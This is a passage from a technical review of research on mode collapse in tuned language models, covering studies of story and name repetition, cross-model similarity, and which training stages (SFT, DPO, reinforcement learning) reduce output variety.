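The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer. To test whether tuning also caused this decline, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and tuned models, but it started lower and fell faster in the tuned ones. In another test, they told the model that its plan had gone wrong. This widened its choices, but least in the most heavily tuned models.

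The quick return to confidence resembles janus's observation that an edited text soon rejoins its usual path. But the test measured only how many continuations were plausible, so a model that became equally confident about a completely different ending would produce the same curve. Base models also narrow again after a disturbance, so renewed confidence is not in itself an effect of tuning.

The researchers also cut answers to exam questions off at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new continuations, using a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy dropped sharply, and more so with later cuts, and they concluded that the model had locked itself into a path. This conclusion is doubtful, because a prefix and a continuation sampled from the same model at the same settings form an ordinary answer, so average accuracy should not change. The drop must come from some other difference,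 such as the settings or the choice of prefixes. An attractor in janus's sense would also bring the new continuations back to the original answer, so accuracy would hardly change.

Neither test counted how often edited answers return to their original endings, so claim 5 remains close to where janus left it.

### Why raising the temperature disappoints

Gu and colleagues tried to flatten Qwen3's choices by raising the temperature, first to as high as 2 and then to as high as 10. The distribution came closer to the target but still failed every statistical test, and at the highest settings the model often failed to give a number in the requested format. For GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues found that on some targets the top answer led by 14 nats, or odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Reducing those odds to 70–30 would take a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

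Banayeeanzade and colleagues distinguished two kinds of calibration in a study of 14 models. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every token that could lead to an acceptable answer above every token that could not. It has good shape calibration if it gives each token a probability in proportion to the number of acceptable answers that begin with it. In the older sense of the word, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the base model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were right, and that tuning had weakened the match. The chart was early evidence from a developer that tuning distorts a model's probabilities, but overconfidence about questions with one right answer is a different problem from a lack of variety.

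When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, it ranked valid tokens above invalid ones but distributed probability poorly. A filter given only the number of valid tokens at each step could keep that many from the top and achieve perfect validity and full variety. In stories, the ranking was also wrong, so no cutoff could keep all the good tokens and drop the bad ones. After the opening word "In", the token that Qwen3.5-35B ranked 208th produced "Ineeded", while the token it ranked 35,007th began a story about Darth Vader's castle that received full marks from the judge, another language model.

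Even if a model ranked tokens perfectly, small losses at each choice would multiply over a longer answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealized model in which each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it. If an answer involves ten choices, each between two valid tokens, and 99% of answers must be valid, their bound limits the model's effective variety to about 2% of the valid answers at any temperature. Real distributions do not follow this pattern exactly, but the researchers found the same worsening with length when they asked for sequences of two, three and four random digits.

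Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, distinguish the quality of a model's outputs from its coverage, the share of good outputs it can produce. On programming problems and stories, raising the temperature increased coverage little or not at all, then reduced it. As with janus's bug question, unacceptable tokens far outnumber acceptable ones. Verine and colleagues estimated that on programming problems, 0.03% of the vocabulary typically holds 90% of the probability.

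Verine and colleagues also observed these failures in models trained with the ordinary next-token objective, so the failures don't show that tuning did more than sharpen the base model.

Verine and colleagues propose changing the training objective so that a model gives more weight to examples it would otherwise neglect. On story writing, one such objective raised the coverage score of a one-billion-parameter model from 8.9 to 12.6 with almost no loss of quality. For a larger tuned model, coverage rose from 4.4 to 26.9, but the quality score fell from 83 to 57.

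## Repeated stories and shared ideas in later models

janus's third claim was that stories unlike the tuning data also converge. The main evidence was the lawyer who kept walking out on LaMDA, and it lost much of its force when an untuned model often ended the story the same way. Researchers have since collected tens of thousands of stories from tuned models. They show convincingly that the stories resemble one another, but few of them checked whether a base model's stories would too.

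### One story for each imagined author

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models in the GPT-3 line. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, was trained to follow instructions without RLHF, according to Hamilton. The other two were text-davinci-003, the RLHF model from the 2023 retest, and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT.

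The prompts asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory from an author with a given education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. Each model received every combination once, for a total of 1,458 stories per model. The experiment therefore tested across-input diversity, or whether a model's stories change when the requested author does.

In literary theory, the "implied author" is the person a reader imagines behind a text, who may be quite unlike the real writer. Hamilton measured implied authorship indirectly with BERTopic, a program that sorts texts into groups by subject and lists the typical words of each group. BERTopic puts stories that share a lot of vocabulary in the same group, and Hamilton took this as a sign that they imply a similar author.

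BERTopic found no coherent topic in most of each older model's stories. The topics it did find were based on words common to all writing, such as "said" and "just". gpt-3.5-turbo's stories formed more groups, with labels as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man", and each group included stories from prompts for many kinds of author. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing whatever demographic details the prompt contained. Hamilton plots how often the topics occur but gives no counts for the names.

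Part of this difference could come from the newer models following instructions better. When a prompt asked for a folktale, davinci-instruct-beta wrote about a woman in new jeans striding through a city, while both newer models began "Once upon a time" and introduced a kind girl from a village. A model that doesn't follow the request will produce more varied stories, but that variety isn't a strength. Better instruction following can't be the whole explanation, though, because text-davinci-003 also wrote a proper folktale and its stories still did not form such specific groups.

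The results do not explain why gpt-3.5-turbo was more repetitive than two of its predecessors on these prompts. Hamilton suspects "overalignment", but OpenAI had not published the tuning data, and the three models differed in more than the amount of tuning. For instance, text-davinci-003 was derived from the code-trained code-davinci-002. RLHF alone is also a poor explanation, since text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF and resembled the older model. The experiment included no base model, so it cannot show how much variety tuning removed from any of the three.

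### Essays with a base model and with a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, did include a base model, davinci. They hired 38 freelance writers to write essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. The writers produced 100 essays alone, 100 with help from davinci and 100 with help from text-davinci-003. The paper calls text-davinci-003 "InstructGPT", but it is not the model that Ouyang and colleagues had described under that name.

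When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the essay. The writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. Writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time with either model, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

Padmakumar and He compared essays on the same question by having gpt-3.5-turbo reduce each one to a list of key points. They then scored the overlap between lists with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts words that two texts share in the same order.

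| | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of essays on one question | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Similarity of the model's five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 were significantly more alike than essays written alone or with davinci, while davinci made no significant difference compared with writing alone. The effect on the finished essays was small, with a similarity score about 8% higher than for writing alone. It may also be less certain than the significance test implies, because the test treats essays as independent. Each writer contributed about eight essays, and each essay's score depends on all the others on the same question.

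Sharing an assistant gave many people the same source of ideas, but this alone was not enough to make their essays noticeably more similar. The base model, davinci, supplied slightly more of the text than text-davinci-003 did (36% against 32%) without noticeably increasing similarity. The parts that people wrote themselves were about as similar with either model, so the increase with text-davinci-003 came from the text it contributed.

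The similarity of the five suggestions is the most useful result for assessing janus's claims, because the suggestions all came from one prompt and human choice played no part in the measurement. Both models were also continuing a text that somebody else had begun, as text-davinci-002 was in the lawyer's story. The comparison between the models is imperfect because they continued different essays and davinci was not the base model of text-davinci-003. An argumentative essay also has no plot, so the result provides little evidence about fiction.

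### When different companies' models agree

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, moved from stories and essays to the open-ended requests people send to chatbots. From a collection of real conversations, they chose 100 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They drew 50 answers to each prompt from each model, sampling at temperature 1 and only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. They studied more than 70 models and described 25 in detail.

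They measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from two different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

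Similarity between models is a separate finding from the narrowing of one model. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average embeddings of two models' answers to one prompt. Two independent answers from model A then have an expected similarity of $\|\mu_A\|^2$, and one answer from each model has an expected similarity of $\mu_A \cdot \mu_B$. These quantities obey

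$$\mu_A \cdot \mu_B \;\le\; \|\mu_A\|\,\|\mu_B\|$$

If answers from two models have an average similarity of 0.81, at least one of the models must have an average similarity of 0.81 or more among its own answers. But two models can each be very repetitive without giving similar answers. For example, when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, tuned models differ in which number they give most often. A user could get more varied numbers by asking several of these models, but this would not work if they all gave the same number most often.

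The causes may differ too, because tuning can make a model repetitive without making it resemble its competitors. For models to agree, they need some common influence, such as similar training data, similar tastes among raters, or text written by one company's model in another company's training set. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and machine-written text as possibilities but could not test them, because the companies keep their training details private. The study also does not compare models before and after tuning, and base models trained on much the same web pages might already agree to some extent.

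#### How similar is 0.8?

For scale, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs answer different prompts and so share no subject. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a fairer comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how one decides that two ideas are different. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8.

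A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Some of the effect remains, because ordinary pairs of answers pass the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. This supports the original measurement, although its meaning is still in doubt.

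Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in about 3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, and the answers were more concentrated on one idea than it implied.

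This example probably exaggerates the general problem, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has collected a good set of human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Elias and the lighthouse

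For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They gave each model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of eleven. More than half contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

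The researchers compared these words' frequencies with those in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's published training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Model stories | Novels | Web fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
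| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

None of these stories came from a base model, but the pre-training data give indirect evidence of what one would write. A base model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would rarely mention Elias or a lighthouse. Post-training is therefore the likely source, but only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain any of the eleven words. Most of the rest have different subjects, and many are fan fiction or adult humour.

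Hamilton and Mimno infer that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when developers combine it with powerful tuning methods. This is plausible, especially since the eleven words are more common in the data for preference tuning and reinforcement learning than in the SFT data. But 3.8% may be the wrong figure to compare with 88.3%, because fan fiction usually answers a request for particular characters, and a model should not use it as a guide when the user has asked only for "a story". A better comparison is the share of lighthouse stories among answers to equally vague requests, which the paper does not give. If that share is high, ordinary imitation explains much of the result.

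The recurring lighthouse resembles the wedding party that OpenAI's over-optimized model reached from any opening. However, the five prompts differ only in a word or two, so the experiment shows that the models repeat themselves when asked for nearly the same thing, but doesn't test whether they return to the lighthouse when asked for something else. Hamilton and Mimno do mention similar behaviour on more complex prompts.

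#### Names in four languages

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied character names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. They asked for stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five pictures or the pictures' names. Without special instructions, more than a fifth of a model's named characters typically shared its most common name. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, as they would if the model chose evenly among about 14 names.

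The researchers compared the characters' names with official name registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the register. In French, Leo came first in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births. Novelists do not choose names in the same proportions as parents do, so a register is only a rough standard. Still, the comparison rules out that the models merely reflect popular taste.

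When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, new favourites appeared. Google's Gemma began to favour the name Hemlock, for example, much as GPT-4o had found a new favourite number when told not to pick 42.

### Do the plots repeat as well?

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) examined repetition in plots, which can differ even between stories that share a detail such as a lighthouse. In one example, GPT-4 continued the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations at temperature 1 had the policeman respond in a similar way. He sent the man down the second street on the left in 50 of them and the second on the right in 18.

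For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 stories, half from a Reddit forum and half from summaries of television episodes. They cut each story into short segments and had GPT-4 or Meta's tuned Llama 3 write 20 new continuations from the end of every segment. GPT-4 then judged whether each later segment of the original had an "echo", meaning a similar plot development, in those continuations. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from segment $j$ that echo segment $i$, the originality score of segment $i$ is

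$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j} \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, an echo counts for more when the model was given less of the story. Human-written stories scored much higher than the models' stories from the same prompts, by more than 6 points in the comparison with Llama 3.

The size of that 6-point gap depends heavily on how the formula treats zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the calculation needs a substitute for zero, which, judging by the published scores, is one in a million. A segment with no echoes then scores 13.8, while a segment with one echo in every 20 continuations scores 3.0. The gap therefore mostly reflects how often segments had no echoes.

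A more serious problem is that the test compares a model's plots with continuations by the same model, but compares people's plots with a model's continuations rather than other people's. People's plots would look original even if people constantly repeated one another. Xu and colleagues partly address this by scoring Llama's stories against GPT-4's continuations. This raised the originality scores by only 0.6 points for television plots and 1.6 for Reddit stories, so the two models evidently share many plot ideas. The researchers also made the continuations less varied by sampling only from the top half of the probability at each step.

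*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) adds the missing comparison by measuring how similar different people's stories are to each other, as well as how similar models' stories are. By both human and automatic judgement, the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Post-training and larger model size both contributed to the similarity. Changing the sampling settings made stories more varied in models without preference tuning but had little effect in models with it. This also fits janus's view that a higher temperature cannot undo the change.

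### The original test, still unrepeated

A proper repeat of janus's test would give a base model and its tuned version the same opening, in a kind of writing absent from the tuning data, and compare how the stories end. Most of these studies do not include the base model. Xu and colleagues do restart stories from many points, as janus did with the lawyer's story.

*Mind the Gap* (2025), the closest match overall, compares story openings from base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using prompts that present the text for completion. Every tuned model's openings were less varied than its base model's on every measure. Rewriting the prompt as a chat instruction usually reduced variety further, which fits janus's remark that questions and instructions were most likely to trigger collapse. Some of the base models' extra variety may have little value, since they often produced repetitive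 text or something other than a story.

These results make it very likely that tuning narrows fiction, even when the user gives an opening and no instruction. They do not establish the part of claim 3 about stories unlike the tuning data. Greentexts were probably rare in OpenAI's tuning data, but today's models have been trained to write ordinary stories. Creative writing made up 58% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, and OLMo 3's post-training data contain tens of thousands of stories.

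The published OLMo 3 data would allow a better test. Researchers could search the data for a form of writing that is absent or nearly absent, then sample complete stories in that form from the base and tuned models. None of these studies did this.

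## Where in training the variety is lost

janus blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. The comparison by Kirk and colleagues began after SFT, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Answering that takes a model whose makers published every stage of its training.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to find where variety is lost by tuning a series of mostly small models under controlled conditions. They measured the spread of next-token probabilities separately from the differences among finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. The stage that appears responsible for the loss may therefore depend on which of the two is measured.

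*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) traced the loss of diversity on reasoning problems to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As the models solved more problems on the first attempt, the share they solved at least once in several attempts fell quickly. Later reinforcement learning did not restore that share.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 tasks and 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model. The Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct versions answer directly, and their SFT used about 2.2 million examples that drew on several OpenAI models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on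 checkable tasks. The six RL-Zero versions went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, and differed in the kind of reward or length of training.

The tasks ranged from summaries, code and maths to stories and contested questions. The team sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any written reasoning before scoring. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

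| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi Score, sixteen answers from the base model were worth about 3.4 unrelated ones, and sixteen from either finished model about 1.8.

These results are hard to reconcile with claim 6 as a general account. Olmo 3 lost about two thirds of its variety without RLHF in the original sense, since no stage trained the model against a reward model fitted to human rankings. SFT accounts for the largest share of the loss in both model lines. This makes the loss in text-davinci-002 less puzzling, because its training method, FeedME, was also a form of SFT.

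RLHF could still be an indirect cause, as with text-davinci-002, because other tuned models generated much of Olmo 3's SFT data and may have passed on their own lack of variety.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, not from the base model. The −38 in the Instruct row is therefore the net of a 62-point fall in Think's SFT and a 24-point rise in Instruct's. This second round of SFT, on different data, made the model more varied, so SFT does not always reduce variety.

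#### Why did DPO cost one line more than the other?

DPO removed 23 points from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much variety the models had left. Think had already lost most of its variety, so both answers in a training pair were close to what it would have written, and DPO had little to change.

Their scores for individual tasks support this. DPO lowered the score by another 2 to 15 points on the seven tasks where Instruct was already at least 47 points below the base model after SFT, and by 19 to 63 points on the six tasks where it was at most 24 points below. Grade-school maths was an exception, where DPO raised the score by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

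The share of the loss attributed to a stage therefore depends on the stages before it. DPO might have removed far more than 23 points if it had been applied directly to the base model, so the table does not measure how harmful each method is in itself.

The explanation for the SFT figures is weaker. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large loss to having only two teacher models write its data. They describe its steeper fall as uniform across all 15 tasks, but in their table, Instruct was less varied than Think after SFT on two sets of instructions, IFEval and WildBench, and about equal on one set of programming problems. The two lines also differ in their prompts, answer format and starting point. The three sources the paper names for Instruct are all OpenAI models, which are not obviously a broader set than two reasoning models from different companies. The researchers did not assign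 these differences at random, so they cannot isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

Both lines ended with nearly the same amount of variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determine when a model loses variety, but not how much remains at the end. Their evidence comes from two lines of one model family and size, which share a base model and a round of SFT.

#### Does reinforcement learning preserve variety?

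RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because on many tasks the training hardly changed the models' answers and so would hardly have changed their variety. The base model solved 56% of the grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%. A language model that judged pairs of stories preferred RL-Zero's about as often as the base model's.

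One RL-Zero version is a better test. After longer training on code, it solved 67% of one set of programming problems on the first attempt, up from 2%, and the embedding distance between its outputs did not fall. However, some of that distance is between programs that work and programs that do not.

Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that narrower rewards reduce variety more. The version rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the version rewarded for working code kept 88%. However, the version with general rewards kept only about 85%, which doesn't fit this pattern. The 99% figure also depends on a single task, predicting the output of code, where the embedding distance doubled.

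Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has been recommended as a way to recover some variety. With this method, Think regained 4 points but Instruct lost 5, and no run included a penalty for comparison.

The low sampling temperature of 0.6 does not explain the large gaps. The base model's embedding distance was 0.32 at that temperature and 0.37 at its recommended settings, a small difference compared with the fall to 0.12 in the finished Think model. The team checked only the base model this way, so the size of the gap at temperature 1 is unknown.

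### More varied words, less varied stories

The change is clearest in stories, because a story prompt has no correct answer. The table gives scores on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-mini chose the model's story over the base model's.

| Model | Word variety (EAD) | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Preferred to base |
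|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think, finished | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97% |
| RL-Zero, maths rewards | 0.33 | 0.54 | 7.0 | 50% |

Most of the loss of variety and most of the measured gain in quality had occurred by the end of SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced Think's variety slightly more, with almost no further gain in measured quality. However, the quality score was already 97% and had little room to rise, so the judge could have missed a real improvement.

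Word variety more than tripled, while variety of meaning fell by almost two thirds. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this to mean that tuned models express the same content in more varied words. In both lines, EAD rose on ten of the 15 tasks and fell on the other five, which were mostly maths and code.

EAD may also rise partly because tuned models no longer repeat themselves within a story. EAD pools the words of all sixteen answers, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers the score as much as a phrase shared between two stories. Base models often get stuck repeating themselves, especially at low temperatures. Sixteen repetitive stories about different things would get a low EAD and a high embedding distance, which is the base model's pattern here.

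The NLI score fell much less. On stories it went from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct, so contradictions still outweighed agreement. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, both finished models had lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance, but Think still scored 1.04 on NLI and Instruct scored 0.95. Think's answers may have kept some real disagreement, or they may have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which, and they could not identify the opinions that disappeared with their measures.

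### Switching the reasoning off

Think was trained differently from Instruct, and it also writes out its reasoning before answering. Writing out the reasoning may lead every attempt to the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each of Think's replies with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer.

The paper reports that variety did not recover on any task, but its scores show recovery on all three summarization tasks. The last row of its table averages the other twelve tasks.

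| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Summaries preferred to the reference, with / without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% / 13% |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% / 50% |
| XSum news | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% / 74% |
| Other twelve tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 | – |

Some of the regained variety probably comes from bad summarizing. On Reddit posts, the judge preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 13% of the time, compared with 26% for the base model's summaries.

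On the other tasks, the result matches the team's description. The average did not change, although accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school maths and by about 30 on geometry. Stories became slightly more varied, with the embedding distance rising from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's. For most purposes, the narrowing is in the model's weights, and a user cannot avoid it by turning off the reasoning. However, the test makes Think answer in a way it was not trained to, so it provides little evidence about a model trained to answer both with and without reasoning.

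### How general is the loss from SFT?

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) applied SFT alone to six models from different developers. They trained the models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers, and used self-BLEU to measure how much the wording of the models' answers overlapped.

| Model | Short stories, before / after SFT | Short instructions, before / after SFT |
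|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 / 22.5 | 12.7 / 44.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 12.3 / 24.5 | 13.9 / 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 / 23.8 | 8.4 / 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 / 22.6 | 12.2 / 44.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 / 24.8 | 17.6 / 46.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 / 22.3 | 31.5 / 44.9 |

The answers became more alike in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and a language model rated their quality higher. The exception was Qwen3's stories. Qwen3 had already been post-trained and kept producing step-by-step reasoning without being prompted to, so its starting score does not represent an untuned model.

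Here SFT reduced the variety of wording, whereas in Olmo 3 it mostly increased it. The results may conflict because the measures differ. Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others, so repetition within a single answer has little effect on it but does affect EAD. The models, data and sampling settings also differed.

### Inheriting the narrowness of the data

In principle, SFT makes a model only as narrow as its examples. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, make this precise by splitting an answer into a choice of content $z$, such as a story's subject and setting, and the writing of the text $y$:

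$$P(y|x) = \sum_z R(z|x)\,Q(y|x,z)$$

$R$ is the probability that the model chooses a given content for the prompt $x$, and $Q$ is the probability that it writes a given text once it has chosen that content. Developers want supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to improve $Q$, but ordinary SFT trains $R$ and $Q$ together, which replaces the wide range of subjects learned in pre-training with the smaller range in the tuning data.

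If this is right, a model should lose more variety the better it fits the tuning data. Springer and colleagues asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had a language model label each story by eight features, including genre, location and the main character's name. The entropy of the labels was lower in models that predicted held-out tuning data better, and it also fell as the number of tuning examples of the same narrow kind grew.

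This would also explain why large models can lose more variety, since they fit the data more closely. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, stories from base models became more varied with model size, while those from tuned models generally became less varied. The released tuned models had undergone other training besides SFT. In the models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, SFT lowered the average entropy by 1.38 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 at 1 billion and 1.68 at 2.5 billion, so the loss did not grow steadily with size.

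A correlation between fit and variety could have other causes, such as longer training, so the team changed the variety of the data directly. From a collection of synthetic stories, they built training sets of about 200,000 examples each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. The variety of topics in the model's own stories followed the variety in its data, and the same happened when they varied the kinds of persona. This is better evidence about data than the comparison between Think and Instruct, because the researchers set the variety themselves and kept the method and the amount of data fixed. However, the stories were simple, and the researchers varied only one label at a time.

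They also tried to protect $R$ by placing short tags before each pre-training passage that named its topic, characters and setting. The SFT examples still included the tags, but the model was not trained to choose them, so its choices stayed close to what it had learned in pre-training. This recovered about 85% of the entropy that ordinary SFT had removed in the 2.5-billion-parameter model, and 73% and 56% in the other two models. Most of the gain disappeared when the 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote without first producing tags, so much of the loss seems to lie in the choice of what to write about. The method requires a developer to redo pre-training.

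### When SFT adds variety

If a model takes on the variety of its examples, training on varied examples should make a narrow model's output more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small chat models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They used human answers to three large opinion surveys, with many people answering each question.

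Variety is measured by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. For a distribution $p$ it is $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$. The model is compared with the human respondents by dividing its collision probability by theirs. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the respondents.

Before the new tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After tuning on about 3,000 survey answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, the Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the Gemma models less varied. SFT on human solutions moved both towards the human level.

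Small amounts of data could do harm. One Qwen model started near the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey after a little tuning, and came back only with more data. Skobelev and colleagues explain this by considering many models $q$, each tuned on a different random sample from the same population. If $b(a)$ is the average error in the probability of answer $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \sum_a \mathrm{Var}\,q(a) + \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)$$

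The variance term is never negative, so random error alone makes models more repetitive. Suppose a model should give heads 50% of the time, but two small samples produce one model that gives heads 60% of the time and another that gives heads 40% of the time. Their average is fair, but each repeats itself 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Only the last term can be negative, which happens when the models tend to underrate the most common answers. If it is negative enough, the models become too varied.

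The team also proved that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A model that matches its target almost perfectly must therefore have almost the right variety. This guarantee is useful for a survey question with five options but very weak for stories. If a prompt has 1,000 equally likely stories, the collision probability is 0.001. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats over the whole story would be an extremely close fit, but the bound would still allow a collision probability of 0.101, equivalent to about ten equally likely stories.

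These results fit those of Springer and colleagues. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its tuning data, and ordinary tuning data are usually less varied than a base model's output. An instruction dataset often has one answer per prompt, while a survey has hundreds per question, so the survey results show what SFT can do with unusually good data.

#### The same data with a different training objective

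The tuning data account for only part of the lost variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko kept Alpaca as the tuning set and changed only the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. They suspected that ordinary SFT neglects rare patterns in the tuning data and also erases variety learned in pre-training.

They tried focal loss to counter the neglect of rare patterns. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, ordinary training minimises $-\log p$, while focal loss minimises $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$. The extra factor makes training concentrate on what the model has not yet learned. With $\gamma = 2$, a correct token that the model already gives 90% probability keeps only 1% of its usual loss, while one given 10% keeps 81%.

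Against forgetting they used an earlier method called GEM. They proved that it amounts to sharpening the model's probabilities before comparing them with the data, so the unsharpened probabilities can stay flatter. Their own method, TOFU, combines the two ideas. These are the average results for short stories over the six models:

| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 13.9 | 3.4 |
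| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 |
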